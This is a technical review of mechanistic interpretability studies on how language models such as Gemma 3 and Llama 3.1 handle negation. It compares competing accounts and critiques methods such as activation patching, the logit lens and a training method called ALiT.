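*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a separate study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3 despite the similar title, describes a comparable process. Negation again merges first with earlier parts of the prompt, in this case the words for the relation being asked about, and reaches the final position in the middle-to-late layers. The study differs on what happens next, emphasising a drop in attention to the subject of the question.

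### Where the combination could happen

At layer 4, "gas" carries a trace of "not", and at layer 14, attention delivers "solid". The model must turn one into the other between these layers. Zhou and colleagues consider it plausible that the vector for "not gas" is initially just the sum of vectors for "not" and "gas". But the formula for an attention head shows that a sum alone has the same limitation as any fixed vector.

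Let g be the part of the vector that stands for "gas" and n the part that stands for "not". A head at the last token that gives this position a weight of a adds

a · (g + n) W_OV = a · g W_OV + a · n W_OV

to the residual stream. The first term would be there without "not". The second is the same whether the negated word is "gas", "ocean" or "Asia", apart from the size of a. It is therefore another fixed vector, which can't by its direct effect favour "solid" in one prompt and "inland" in the next.

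A model could get around this in two ways. The feed-forward blocks at "gas" could respond to the combination of g and n before layer 14 and write a new vector, such as one for "solid", which attention then only has to copy. Or "not" could affect the weight a. For example, a head's matrix W_OV could turn "gas" into "solid" and "ocean" into "inland", and the head could attend to such a word only if the word's representation contains information from "not". The head would then produce "solid" itself, so no neuron would have to compute it at the earlier position.

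The patching and sink experiments replace or remove a head's whole output, including both its weights and the content it copies, so they can't distinguish between these two possibilities. The claim that the model constructs the concept before moving it therefore goes a little further than the evidence. The evidence better supports the claim that the concept is present in the attention output by the time it reaches the last token.

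### Counting tokens for and against

A few good examples such as "solid" are weak evidence, because the researchers might have noticed them among many that made no sense. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked the whole dataset. For every negated prompt, they took the attention output at the last token in each layer from 10 to 18 and used the logit lens to list the ten tokens it raised most. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then marked the tokens related to "not Y". It counted antonyms of Y, things incompatible with Y, and concepts that strongly imply "not Y".

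The annotator found at least one such token in at least one layer in over 80 percent of the examples. The researchers counted suppression in the same way, but looked for words related to Y itself among the tokens that the attention output lowered most. When Y was "Europe", these included "Europeans", "european" and "europe". The annotator found at least one in over 30 percent of the examples. The difference between the two figures is the main quantitative reason for calling construction the more important mechanism.

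The bar for a match is low. Nine layers with ten tokens each give 90 opportunities per example, and one is enough. If the annotator accepts an irrelevant token with probability q, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − q)^90

This reaches 80 percent when q is only 1.8 percent, and 30 percent when q is 0.4 percent. Neighbouring layers often raise the same tokens, which reduces the effective number of opportunities, so the error rate would have to be higher to reach these percentages. Even so, the counts mean little without an estimate of how many matches would occur by chance. Zhou and colleagues don't give one, and their test with random answer tokens concerns sensitivity rather than these counts.

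The instructions to the annotator encourage both caution and leniency. They exclude ambiguous cases, formatting debris and speculative connections. But they also describe the task as finding evidence that the model represents "not Y", and the worked example includes loose connections. It lists "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable", on the grounds that what doesn't decompose remains, and suggests that "commercial" could be related to being unnatural.

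Earlier work shows why comparison with random vectors matters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked graduate students to look for themes shared by at least four of the 30 tokens that a neuron's output vector raises most. In GPT-2, the students assigned 37 percent of the tokens to a theme, compared with 16 percent of the tokens from random vectors with matching statistics. In a model trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55.1 and 22.7 percent. The rate for random vectors was thus about two-fifths of the rate for real ones. The relative difference was much larger for themes based on meaning rather than grammar or names, at 24.9 percent against 4 percent in GPT-2.

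Accidental matches can also skew the comparison between 80 and 30 percent, because they are much more likely for construction than for suppression. "Not in Asia" covers every place in Europe, Africa and the Americas, while only words connected with Asia count as evidence for suppression. The method can also miss suppression. A head can lower "oxygen" enough to change the answer without putting it among the ten lowest tokens in the vocabulary, since rare word fragments may rank even lower.

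The annotator also saw outputs only from negated prompts. If attention raised "America" just as strongly in "A country that is indeed in Asia is", the increase would be a response to the topic of countries rather than to negation. Counting such cases on the original prompts would settle this.

The distribution of matches across layers is evidence against pure chance. In Llama, both counts peak at layer 14, where cutting attention also did the most damage, and in Mistral the construction count similarly tracks the ablation results. False matches should be spread more evenly across layers, unless the outputs of the peak layers contain more recognisable words of every kind.

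### Features that raise fitting answers

Zhou and colleagues traced the signal from layer 14 to the answer by using direct logit attribution to measure how much each later feed-forward block in Llama adds to the new answer's lead over the original one. A block's first score is its contribution in the negated run minus its contribution in the original run. Its second score compares the negated run with a negated run in which they had cut attention. They kept the blocks that ranked in the top ten on both scores, which were roughly between layers 17 and 25.

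They then split the output of these blocks into SAE features, scored the features in the same way, and inspected the highest-scoring ones by hand. The table shows some of the results next to what the middle-layer attention output had raised for the same phrase.

| Negated phrase | Raised by middle-layer attention | Raised by a later feature |
|---|---|---|
| not in Asia | "America" | Western places, such as "London", "Paris" and "USA" |
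| not biodegradable | "remaining" | words to do with rubbish, such as "litter" and "plastic" |
| not a gas at room temperature | "solid" | words for metals, such as "silver" |

For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, a feature at layer 21 raised "Win", "Windows" and ".exe". Such examples of a general concept turning into specific answers are appealing but few. The researchers examined 50 features for each of about 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable features that raise fitting words, spread across 8 of the prompts. In the other prompts, either the features made no sense or the score came from the part of the output that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

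Selecting features by score also favours those that raise words like the new answer, because a feature scores highly if it raises the new answer itself. But a feature could have scored equally well by lowering the original answer. On inspection, the words these features raised were related to the concept, while those they lowered were mostly uninterpretable, which offers some support for the view that models construct the negated concept.

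This agrees with what Geva and colleagues found about feed-forward layers in ordinary text. When a layer replaced the top-ranked candidate, its ten strongest neurons gave the old candidate an average score close to zero (0.1 in GPT-2 and −0.01 in the Wikipedia model). The candidate lost its place mostly because the scores of other words rose above its own. Both models are old, and the texts weren't chosen for negation, but a negated concept that works by raising the scores of alternatives would be consistent with how these layers behave.

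The evidence is weakest on whether the signal's content causes its effect. The ablations show that attention around layer 14 matters for negated prompts, and the logit lens shows that its output often contains words like "solid". Neither shows that the output matters *because* it contains "solid". The same attention might also deliver a general signal to change the prediction, with "solid" as a by-product.

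A similar doubt applies to the later features. London and Paris are reasonable answers for "not in Asia", but a model might be just as likely to give them for "not in Africa". Yoon and colleagues find that the neurons behind new answers in Gemma 3-12B tend to promote similar candidates even when the original answers differ. These candidates may therefore be defaults rather than concepts built to exclude a particular Y.

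## The view that models weaken the original answer and fall back on a favourite

The fifth account is that "not" weakens the retrieval of Madrid and the model outputs a default such as Paris, without computing which cities are not the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues proposed this account in October 2026. They traced the mechanism in most detail in Gemma 3 12B and ran shorter checks in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

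### Two sources of support for an answer

The account builds on earlier work about how models recall facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-J and a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early feed-forward blocks add many facts about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name. Information from "is owned by" then reaches the final position, and attention heads there extract "Apple" from that vector. When the researchers blocked the final position's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent.

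*Summing Up the Facts* reports that some attention heads in Pythia-2.8B attend mainly to the subject, such as "Germany", and raise the scores of facts about it. Others attend mainly to the words for the relation, such as "has capital city", and raise the scores of many capitals, including wrong ones. These relation heads favour some cities over others, and their favourites barely change with the country, although preliminary results suggest that this is less true of larger models. The right answer usually scores highest because both the subject and the relation contribute to its score.

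Suppose, as an invented example, that "not" reduces only the support an answer gets from the subject, which here is the country's name. The words "the capital of" give Paris a score of 4.5 and Madrid and Tokyo 3 each, and the country's name adds 4 to the score of its own capital.

| Invented example | Madrid | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, full support from the country | 7 | 4.5 | 3 |
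| Spain, support cut to a quarter | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Spain, support cut to a half | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| France, full support from the country | 3 | 8.5 | 3 |
| France, support cut to zero | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

For Spain, cutting the support for Madrid to a quarter puts Paris first, but cutting it to half leaves Madrid first. For France, Paris still ranks first even with its support removed completely. A model that works like this should repeat both strongly supported answers and its favourites.

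Yoon and colleagues contrast this with psychological accounts of negation, in which people use the original meaning to help determine what to exclude. If models did the same, knowing the answer well should make it easier to avoid.

### Repeated answers in current models

Yoon and colleagues built their benchmark from six existing sets of questions. PopQA and RippleEdits test factual knowledge, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning about fictional people, and GQA and PTR contain questions about images. A program inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question, making only small grammatical adjustments otherwise, which it also made to the original. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then checked 126,756 pairs for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation applied to the whole statement, and accepted 105,048. Most of the rejected questions contained "never", which adds a claim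 about time, as in "What is never the capital of India?"

Each model answered the original and the negated prompt separately. The researchers kept the cases in which the original answer was right and counted how often the model gave the same answer to the negated prompt. When the answer changed, they checked whether the new one was the right kind of thing, such as a city, but not whether it was factually correct. The table gives averages over all six sets of questions, except for Llama and OLMo, whose averages cover only the four sets without images.

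| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Original answer repeated | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
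| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, do no better than the best open one. When a model changes its answer, it nearly always names the right kind of thing, so models fail much more often by repeating the original answer than by giving a nonsensical one. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, including its own. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of its decisions about Gemma 3 12B, but that check doesn't show how fairly it judges its own answers.

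Both expected patterns appeared. Models repeated an answer more often when they had originally given it a higher probability, although the strength of this relationship varied by model. To test for favourites, the researchers found each model's most common answer to the negated questions about each relation. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and question set, the model changed its answer less often when its original answer was also this favourite. The researchers call this preference for particular answers *negation bias*.

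Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, had found similar behaviour in older models that received a passage with each question. Mistral-7B named Jimi Hendrix both when asked who set fire to his guitar at the 1967 Monterey Pop festival and when asked who did not. When four models could answer freely, they gave the original question's correct answer to both versions in 26 to 43 percent of all cases. Repetition was more common for well-known answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 31 percentage points higher for the most popular quarter of answers than for the least popular quarter.

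Extra reasoning can make models repeat the answer much less often. Kim and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to reason for longer repeated it in 17.4 percent of cases, compared with 46.9 percent for the ordinary version. The higher rate is therefore not a fixed limit for a model of this size.

### How "not" reaches the final position

To study the mechanism, Yoon and colleagues used pairs in which the model had given a suitable new answer (1,540 pairs for Gemma 3 12B). They patched the information that attention carries from one group of words to another, four layers at a time, and measured how far this moved the gap between the new and original answers back towards its original value.

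"Not" has little direct influence on the final position, since patching that path moved the gap by only 1.3 percent. It has more influence on the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", where patching had its largest effect, 15.1 percent, in layers 8 to 11. Patching the path from these words to the final position had its largest effect, 21.9 percent, in layers 22 to 25. The effect of the path from the remaining words of the prompt also peaked in those layers. This order suggests that "not" first changes the representation of "the capital of", which later affects the final position. But the researchers patched each path separately, so the results don't establish that these steps form a single chain.

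The path from "Spain" to the final position had its largest effect (15.6 percent) later, in layers 28 to 31. Further tests showed that this effect came mainly from a change in how much the heads attend to "Spain", rather than in the information stored there.

If the shift that "not" causes at the final position specified an answer to exclude or a replacement to give, we would expect its direction to vary more between questions than the measurements suggest. At layer 22, the shifts have an average cosine of 0.853 with the mean shift. This leaves room for some variation, since about a quarter of a typical shift's squared length lies outside the mean direction (1 − 0.853² ≈ 0.27).

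Subtracting the mean shift restored the original answer most often around layer 25 in Gemma 3 12B, in up to 48.6 percent of cases. At layer 24 the rate was 41.8 percent, compared with 4.6 percent without the subtraction. The subtraction also moved the outputs of later attention heads and feed-forward blocks towards their values in the original prompt. Yoon and colleagues therefore call the direction a negation signal that causes later layers to change the answer. It plays a similar role to the shared direction in translation.

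The signal has a much weaker effect outside the Gemma family. In Gemma 3 4B, subtracting it raised the share of original answers from 13.8 to 40.1 percent. In Qwen3.5 9B, the share rose from 1.1 to 11.6 percent, and in Llama 3.1 8B it hardly changed (19.6 to 19.7 percent). The researchers used layer 24 for both Qwen and Llama, but it was not the best choice for either. In a later experiment on factual questions, they used layer 14 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen and repeated the subtraction while the model wrote its answer. Only 21.3 percent of Llama's answers and 11.1 percent of Qwen's matched the originals.

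### What changes in the later layers

Yoon and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that respond to the signal. They ranked attention heads by how much "not" changed their attention at the final position. For neurons, they used the score

Δm · ∂g/∂m

where Δm is the change in the neuron's activation and g is the new answer's lead over the original answer in log probability. The derivative estimates how much a small change in the activation would affect that lead. The top 1 percent of the 353,280 neurons they scored accounted for 39.7 percent of the total positive score.

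In original prompts, head 13 of layer 31 (L31H13) in Gemma 3 12B attends to the source of the answer, such as the word "Spain", and raises the original answer. When the model successfully changes its answer, the share of the head's attention on these words falls from 36.3 to 8.6 percent. The researchers interpret this as weakened retrieval, because Geva and colleagues showed that such heads retrieve answers from the subject.

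The effect of this one head, L31H13, is small. Restoring only what it had fetched from the source of the answer raised the original answer's log probability by 0.129, making it about 14 percent more probable, and closed just 0.8 percent of the gap. Restoring the full outputs of the five heads whose attention changed most closed 21.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for random heads. But that test includes everything the heads fetched from every word, and some of the five mainly support the category. The earlier result of 15.6 percent is better evidence for weakened retrieval. It covers all the heads in four layers, but only the information from words such as "Spain".

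Other heads attend more to "the capital of" when the prompt is negated. Under the logit lens, their outputs raise the logits of words connected with the right kind of answer. For a question about colour, head L26H3 raises "color", "colour" and "pigment". Head L25H8 raises a range of possible answers without consistently favouring the one the model chooses.

The evidence that these heads only promote the category is mixed. In 36 examples, L25H8 raised the possible answers slightly less with negation than without it (0.069 compared with 0.081), so the increase in attention did not produce a stronger output. When the researchers removed the head's output from negated prompts, the new answer's log probability fell by 0.489, but the original answer's rose by 1.468. If the head supported every city equally, removing its output should not have made Madrid more likely, so that output must also make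 the original answer less likely, either directly or through later layers.

The researchers also restored the 256 highest-scoring neurons to their activations in the original prompt. This closed 24.7 percent of the gap, compared with 0.1 percent for random neurons. The highest-scoring neurons tend to promote the same few candidates within a category even when the original answers differ, as one would expect of a default answer.

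Yoon and colleagues looked for the favourite in the model's activations by searching for a four-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that controls the choice between answers of the same kind. They optimised it so that replacing its four coordinates in "What is the capital of Spain?" with those from "What is the capital of France?" would shift the answer from Madrid towards Paris. A separate four-dimensional subspace controls the kind of answer, such as a city or a sport. They found both subspaces using only the original prompts, without "not", and then examined how adding "not" changed the activations in each. "Not" left the kind of answer largely unchanged. Within each category, it moved the choice of answer in a similar direction, towards the model's most common answer under negation, whatever the original answer had been.

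These coordinates capture only some of the model's preference. In a test on original questions about cities, replacing them moved Gemma 3 12B's preference about 32 percent of the way to the other answer. The rest of the stream could therefore still contain information about which answer to exclude.

A final experiment links the signal to these heads and neurons. After the researchers removed the signal from Gemma 3 12B, the model gave the original answer in 56.6 percent of cases, measured on 612 pairs of factual prompts. They then restored the selected heads and neurons to their normal values for the negated prompt, still leaving the signal out, and the share fell to 17.4 percent. Most of the signal's effect on the answer therefore passes through this small set of components. The same procedure reduced the share in the other three models too, for example from 21.3 to 13.6 percent in Llama.

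### Withdrawing support is not pushing down

Yoon and colleagues describe the drop in attention as suppressing retrieval of the original answer, and sometimes as suppressing the answer itself. The word "suppressing" fits the result, since the original answer is weaker than it was with the original prompt, but the head that causes this doesn't directly suppress the answer.

Suppose that L31H13 would add 10 to Madrid's logit if it gave "Spain" all its attention. With 36.3 percent of its attention on "Spain", it adds 3.63. In the negated prompt, with 8.6 percent, it adds 0.86, a change of −2.77. If researchers apply the logit lens to this difference, Madrid appears among the tokens that the head lowers, even though the head raises Madrid's logit in both prompts. By contrast, the copy-suppressing head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of the word it attends to. Weakening retrieval can at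 most reduce a head's support for Madrid to zero, so it can't offset support that Madrid receives from elsewhere.

The neurons may actively suppress the original answer. When the researchers doubled the change that "not" causes in the 256 neurons, the original answer's log probability fell by 8.26 and the new answer's by 1.06, so the new answer's lead grew by 7.20. Yoon and colleagues attribute this mainly to suppression of the original answer. The drops alone can't confirm that, since both answers would also become less probable if the neurons raised a third candidate. In one of their examples, however, the logit lens shows the neurons' output raising "Blue" and lowering "Red", the original answer. Weakened retrieval describes the attention heads better than it describes the whole mechanism.

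### Why models repeat the original answer

When Gemma 3 12B repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are smaller. L31H13's attention to the source of the answer falls from 38.1 to 17.2 percent, compared with a fall from 36.3 to 8.6 percent in successful cases. Differences between questions don't fully explain this, because the gap also appears in the 150 questions where the model changed its answer with some forms of negation and repeated it with others. For these questions, the head's attention after negation was 8.5 percent when the answer changed and 16.2 percent when it didn't.

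Two further experiments count against the simple explanation that the model repeats Madrid because it retrieves too much from "Spain". In 606 cases of repetition, the researchers removed everything that five retrieval heads had fetched from the source of the answer. The model still gave the original answer in 94.9 percent of cases. Doubling the neurons' changes reduced this to 58.6 percent, and doing both reduced it to 57.6 percent. Strengthening the neurons' changes can therefore often correct a failure, but cutting off these heads as well adds almost nothing.

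Yoon and colleagues also checked whether the retrieval heads support the original answer more strongly in questions where negation later fails. They removed the heads' contributions on the original prompts and measured how much the answer's log probability fell. The average drop was 0.047 in failures and 0.084 in successes, a difference that could be due to chance. In Gemma 3 4B, the heads' support was clearly weaker in failures. If negation fails because the original answer has strong support, most of that support must come from other heads or from the feed-forward blocks.

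Negation bias can make a model repeat the excluded answer even when no part of the mechanism is too weak. If the model's favourite is Paris and the question is "What is not the capital of France?", the neurons that would normally supply a replacement may promote Paris, the answer it should exclude. Amplifying their usual effect could then make the mistake worse.

### Training models to exaggerate their own reaction

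Yoon and colleagues conclude that models often react to "not" in the right direction but too weakly, especially when they are confident. Their training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), therefore exaggerates the reaction. It starts from the logits that the untrained model gives for the first token of the answer, and computes

target = ℓ_orig + β(ℓ_neg − ℓ_orig)

where ℓ_orig and ℓ_neg are the logits in the original and negated prompts. With β = 1, the target is just what the model already does with the negated prompt, and a larger β extends the change. The method chooses the smallest β, from 1 up to a limit of 20, at which some other token leads the original answer by at least as much as the original answer used to lead its closest rival.

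In the example below, Madrid originally leads Paris by 3, so another city has to lead Madrid by 3 in the target.

| Invented example | Madrid | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 8 (93.6%) | 5 (4.7%) | 4 (1.7%) |
| Negated prompt | 7 (69.0%) | 6 (25.4%) | 4.5 (5.7%) |
| Change caused by "not" | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Target with β = 3 | 5 (4.4%) | 8 (88.3%) | 5.5 (7.3%) |

In the target, Paris leads Madrid by (5 + β) − (8 − β) = 2β − 3. This reaches 3 when β = 3, while Tokyo would need a β of about 4.7. If Madrid's original logit had been 10, its lead would have been 5, and the same reaction to "not" would need β = 5. A more confident original answer therefore gets a larger correction. Which city takes the lead depends on the model's reaction to "not", so no one has to choose it.

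Training then moves the model's probabilities for the negated prompt towards the target and penalises changes to its answers to original prompts. The method can't help if "not" makes every alternative less likely relative to the original answer, because no value of β is then large enough and the target stays the same as the model's existing behaviour.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B for two passes through 14,951 pairs from PopQA. They compared ALiT with three existing methods, which also included the penalty for changing answers to original prompts:

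- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability p of the original answer by minimising −log(1 − p). It doesn't specify what to say instead.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give a particular alternative, which the researchers took from another question about the same relation.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer such an alternative to the original answer.

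Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, had already used unlikelihood training for negation in BERT. They gave the model a sentence such as "Humans have a rational soul", followed by "Humans do not have a rational …", and trained it not to fill the gap with "soul". On a separate set of negated factual statements, BERT's first choice was the excluded answer an average of about 9 percent of the time before training and about 4 percent after. One of their examples hints at a side effect. For "Charles Nodier did not die in", the model's first choice was "Paris" before training, but afterwards its top three were "vain", "error" and "doubt", which fit the grammar but don't name a place.

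The next table shows what each method did to Gemma 3 12B. In each cell, the first number is for unseen PopQA questions and the second for the other five sets. Diversity is 100 percent minus the share of the most common answer within a group of similar questions.

| Method | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 / 46.9% | 99.7 / 96.6% | 90.9 / 80.1% |
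| ALiT | 96.6 / 85.0% | 99.9 / 97.6% | 86.5 / 76.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0 / 89.4% | 54.0 / 57.7% | 75.2 / 84.5% |
| SFT | 96.8 / 86.5% | 100.0 / 99.1% | 8.0 / 39.1% |
| DPO | 100.0 / 99.2% | 42.8 / 52.6% | 73.6 / 83.7% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO nearly always stop the model from repeating itself on PopQA, but about half of its new answers are the wrong kind of answer. Their high diversity on the other five sets is therefore weak evidence of success. SFT keeps the right kind of answer and changes slightly more answers than ALiT, but on PopQA a single answer accounts for 92 percent of the replies in a typical group. All four methods had little effect on accuracy on the original questions, and average scores on four general tests fell by at most 1.1 points.

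SFT's reliance on one answer makes negation bias worse. When the original answer was not the favourite, SFT raised the rate of changed answers from 53.2 to 94.8 percent. When it was the favourite, the rate fell from 34.2 to 18.8 percent. Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT raised the rates to 67.1 and 40.2 percent. These two figures can't come from the same cases as the overall rates of 96.6 and 85.0 percent, because an average of the two groups can't be higher than both. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear how much ALiT helps when the original answer is the favourite.

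ALiT's success supports the view that the model's reaction to "not" is usually too weak. It is much weaker evidence about what produces the reaction, because the method uses only the logits, not retrieval. Exaggerating the change that "not" makes to the logits could work just as well if the model built a concept of "not Y", as Zhou and colleagues propose, or if some of its neurons lowered Madrid's logit.

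## Where the accounts disagree and what would separate them

Some of the five accounts are compatible, and a model could use different mechanisms for different questions. The accounts conflict only where they predict different changes in the scores. The table shows their predictions for a prompt that excludes Y.

| Account | Score of the original answer | Scores of the alternatives | Main models studied |
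|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | Depends on later layers | Depend on later layers | Gemma 3, Qwen and Llama 3.1, up to 12 billion parameters |
| Reversal | Falls, along with similar words | Words at the other end of the scale rise | GPT-2 Small, Pythia, Llama |
| Suppression | Falls because a component pushes it down | Rise only relative to the original answer | GPT-2, Pythia |
| Construction | May not change | Those that fit "not Y" rise, so they vary with Y | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B |
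| Weakened retrieval | Falls because it loses support | The same favourites rise, whatever Y is | Gemma 3 12B |

The accounts disagree mainly about whether the negation direction excludes an answer by itself or causes later layers to exclude it, and whether the alternatives depend on which answer is negated.

### Does the direction exclude an answer by itself?

No fixed vector can exclude the right answer to every question through its direct effect on the output, so a negation direction must work at least partly through later layers. It is harder to tell how much of its effect is direct, because a fixed vector can produce much of the same effect just by favouring a default answer.

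Yoon and colleagues restore the original answers to different questions by subtracting the mean shift from negated prompts, but this doesn't settle whether later layers retrieve each answer. A direction that only raised the score of Paris could put Paris first in both the question about Spain and the one about Japan. Subtracting it would then bring back Madrid in one and Tokyo in the other, even if no later layer responded to the change.

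The measurements inside the network are more informative. The subtraction also moved the outputs of later attention and feed-forward blocks towards their values in the original prompt. Yoon and colleagues altered only the final position and left the effects of "not" on "Spain" and "the capital of" in place, so the later changes were responses to the altered vector. But they compared the changes by cosine similarity, which ignores size, so a weak response can score as high as a full one. In the Gemma models, this comparison also used two or three times the mean shift, which is more than "not" normally causes.

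The experiment that restores selected heads and neurons after the subtraction gives a rough estimate of the indirect effect. In Gemma 3 12B, the subtraction moved the gap between the new and original answers 32.3 percent of the way back to its original value, but only 9.2 percent when the selected components were held at their normal values for the negated prompt. About 70 percent of the effect therefore passed through those components. The same calculation gives 61 percent for Gemma 3 4B, 56 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 80 percent for Qwen3.5 9B, although the whole effect in Qwen was only 5 percent. The remainder may be the direction's direct effect or may pass through other heads and neurons. Unless some of those other components have the opposite effect, the direct effect in Gemma 3 12B is at most about 28 percent of the total.

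This supports the view that the direction is mainly a signal to later layers, at least on factual questions where Gemma changes its answer. It doesn't explain why subtracting the direction fails to restore the original answer in about half of cases. "Not" also changes earlier positions in the prompt, which later heads can still read after the subtraction. The mean direction may also omit something specific to the question, or be too small to undo an unusually large shift.

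In a related experiment, Yoon and colleagues took pairs of original prompts with different answers and replaced the whole vector at the final position of one prompt with the vector from the other. For prompts about cities, this moved the model's preference 69.8 percent of the way to the other answer in Gemma 3 12B at layer 38, but only 13.5 percent in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 13. Evidently, either most of the information that determines Llama's answer has not reached the final position by layer 13, or later attention heads copy it there again from other positions.

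The same kind of replacement, this time replacing the negated prompt's final vector at layer 25 with the one from its own original prompt, would help explain the unrestored half. If Madrid returned much more often than after subtracting the mean, the mean would be missing something specific to the question. If it returned equally often, the rest of the effect of "not" would probably lie at other positions.

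### What averaging removes

Yoon et al. and Nguyen et al. both average over varied examples, which discards any effect "not" has in only one question. This selects for a general signal, which partly explains why they found one.

The individual shifts may still contain information about which answer to exclude. Their average cosine of 0.853 with the mean in Gemma 3 12B leaves some room for it. There may be more room if a single outsized number inflates that cosine, as it did for the translation directions in the same model. If one such number accounts for a share m of the squared length of two vectors, with the same sign in both, their cosine is

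m + (1 − m) r

where r is the cosine of everything else. With m = 0.8, an overall cosine of 0.853 would correspond to an r of only 0.27. Yoon and colleagues don't mention a correction for this, so the true similarity of their shifts is uncertain.

None of this undermines the result of the subtraction. A vector with almost no answer-specific content was enough to bring back many different answers. But the mean is a poor place to look for an exclusion, because averaging would have removed it.

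### Built from the excluded concept or supplied by default?

Zhou and colleagues find that models make words that fit "not Y" more likely, while Yoon and colleagues find that models boost much the same words whatever the original answer was. The two studies differ in so many respects that both could be right.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | "An animal that is not an amphibian is" | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
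| What the prompt excludes | A group that it names | One answer that it doesn't name |
| Main model | Llama-3.1-8B, base version | Gemma 3 12B, trained to follow instructions |
| Answers compared | Answers chosen in advance | The model's own two answers |
| Cases used to study alternatives | All negated prompts | Only those with a suitable new answer |
| Main reading of outputs | Tokens raised in the negated prompt | Changes between original and negated prompt |

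The type of task may matter most. Some categories have two sides; for example, a whole number that is not even is odd. In such a category, any fixed default is wrong for one of the two questions, so a model has to take account of Y. Capitals form an open set with nearly 200 members. "Not the capital of Spain" fits every other city, and Paris is a good answer to every such question except the one about France. Training would therefore reward construction much more in two-sided categories than in open ones. The prompts of Zhou and colleagues include colours, careers and cities as well as gases, and the published counts don't separate the types.

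The choice of model may matter too. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, but Zhou and colleagues use the base version and Yoon and colleagues use the Instruct version. Zhou and colleagues find that attention around layer 14 is important for negation and raises words like "solid". In the Instruct version, the subtraction has its largest effect on the gap at layer 13. Because these layers are so close, both groups may well be looking at the same step.

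The evidence for defaults is much weaker in Llama than in Gemma. The four-dimensional subspaces that control the choice within a category moved preferences by 32 to 38 percent in Gemma 3 12B and by 9 to 14 percent in Llama. Nobody has counted words that fit "not Y" in Gemma 3 12B, so each account has its best evidence in a model where the other is almost untested.

Even in Gemma, a single default answer can't explain every success. When the original answer was also the default, Gemma 3 12B still changed its answer in 34.2 percent of cases. Information about what to exclude could have moved another candidate ahead of the default, and so could weakened retrieval if that candidate was already close behind. These cases deserve separate study because they are the only successes in which the default would have been wrong.

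Two further results from Gemma fit either view. First, the most important neurons vary between relations, with the top 256 for one relation overlapping with the overall top 256 by only 21.5 percent on average. The replacement therefore depends on the category, but it may or may not depend on which item in that category is excluded. Second, under negation, the attention head L31H12 raises the scores of candidates of the right kind and also weakens the preference for the original answer, so promotion and exclusion don't always happen in separate components.

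### Human studies cited for different conclusions

Both groups cite research on people. Yoon and colleagues cite Fischler and colleagues (1983), Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), and Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) for the view that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. Zhou and colleagues cite Hasson and Glucksberg (2006), Papeo and colleagues (2016) and Zuanazzi and colleagues (2024) for the view that people build a representation of the negated concept.

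These views are compatible, since a person could think of a gas first and then arrive at "solid". The literature also doesn't divide neatly between them. Yoon and colleagues' review of earlier work cites Nieuwland and Kuperberg again, along with Zuanazzi and colleagues, for the idea that negation interacts with context and available alternatives while the meaning is still forming. According to the title of Zuanazzi and colleagues' study, negation "mitigates rather than inverts" the neural representations of adjectives. On that description, "not good" is a weaker form of "good", which resembles the partial reversals of sentiment in GPT-2 Small more than the construction of an opposite.

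Yoon and colleagues conclude that models process negation differently from people, and that this difference causes many of the models' failures. But they compare the models with published accounts of human negation, not with people answering the same questions. Human studies can help researchers decide what to look for in a model, but they can't show which mechanism it uses.

### What the methods can miss

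Both groups rely on the logit lens to decide what a component promotes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, cautions that the lens shows what information is present in an activation, not what the model will output or what it uses internally. Later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and they may use information that doesn't appear among the top tokens. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) adds that middle layers may do more than predict the next token.

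The logit lens is especially unreliable for tokens whose probability is lowered. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does, and others less. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias lasted until the very end of the network. A list of the ten lowest tokens may contain tokens that the lens ranks low in any prompt, which would hide real suppression. Comparing the readings for the original and negated prompts removes whatever part of the bias is the same in both. Yoon and colleagues make this comparison, using the same final normalisation for both outputs, but Zhou and colleagues don't.

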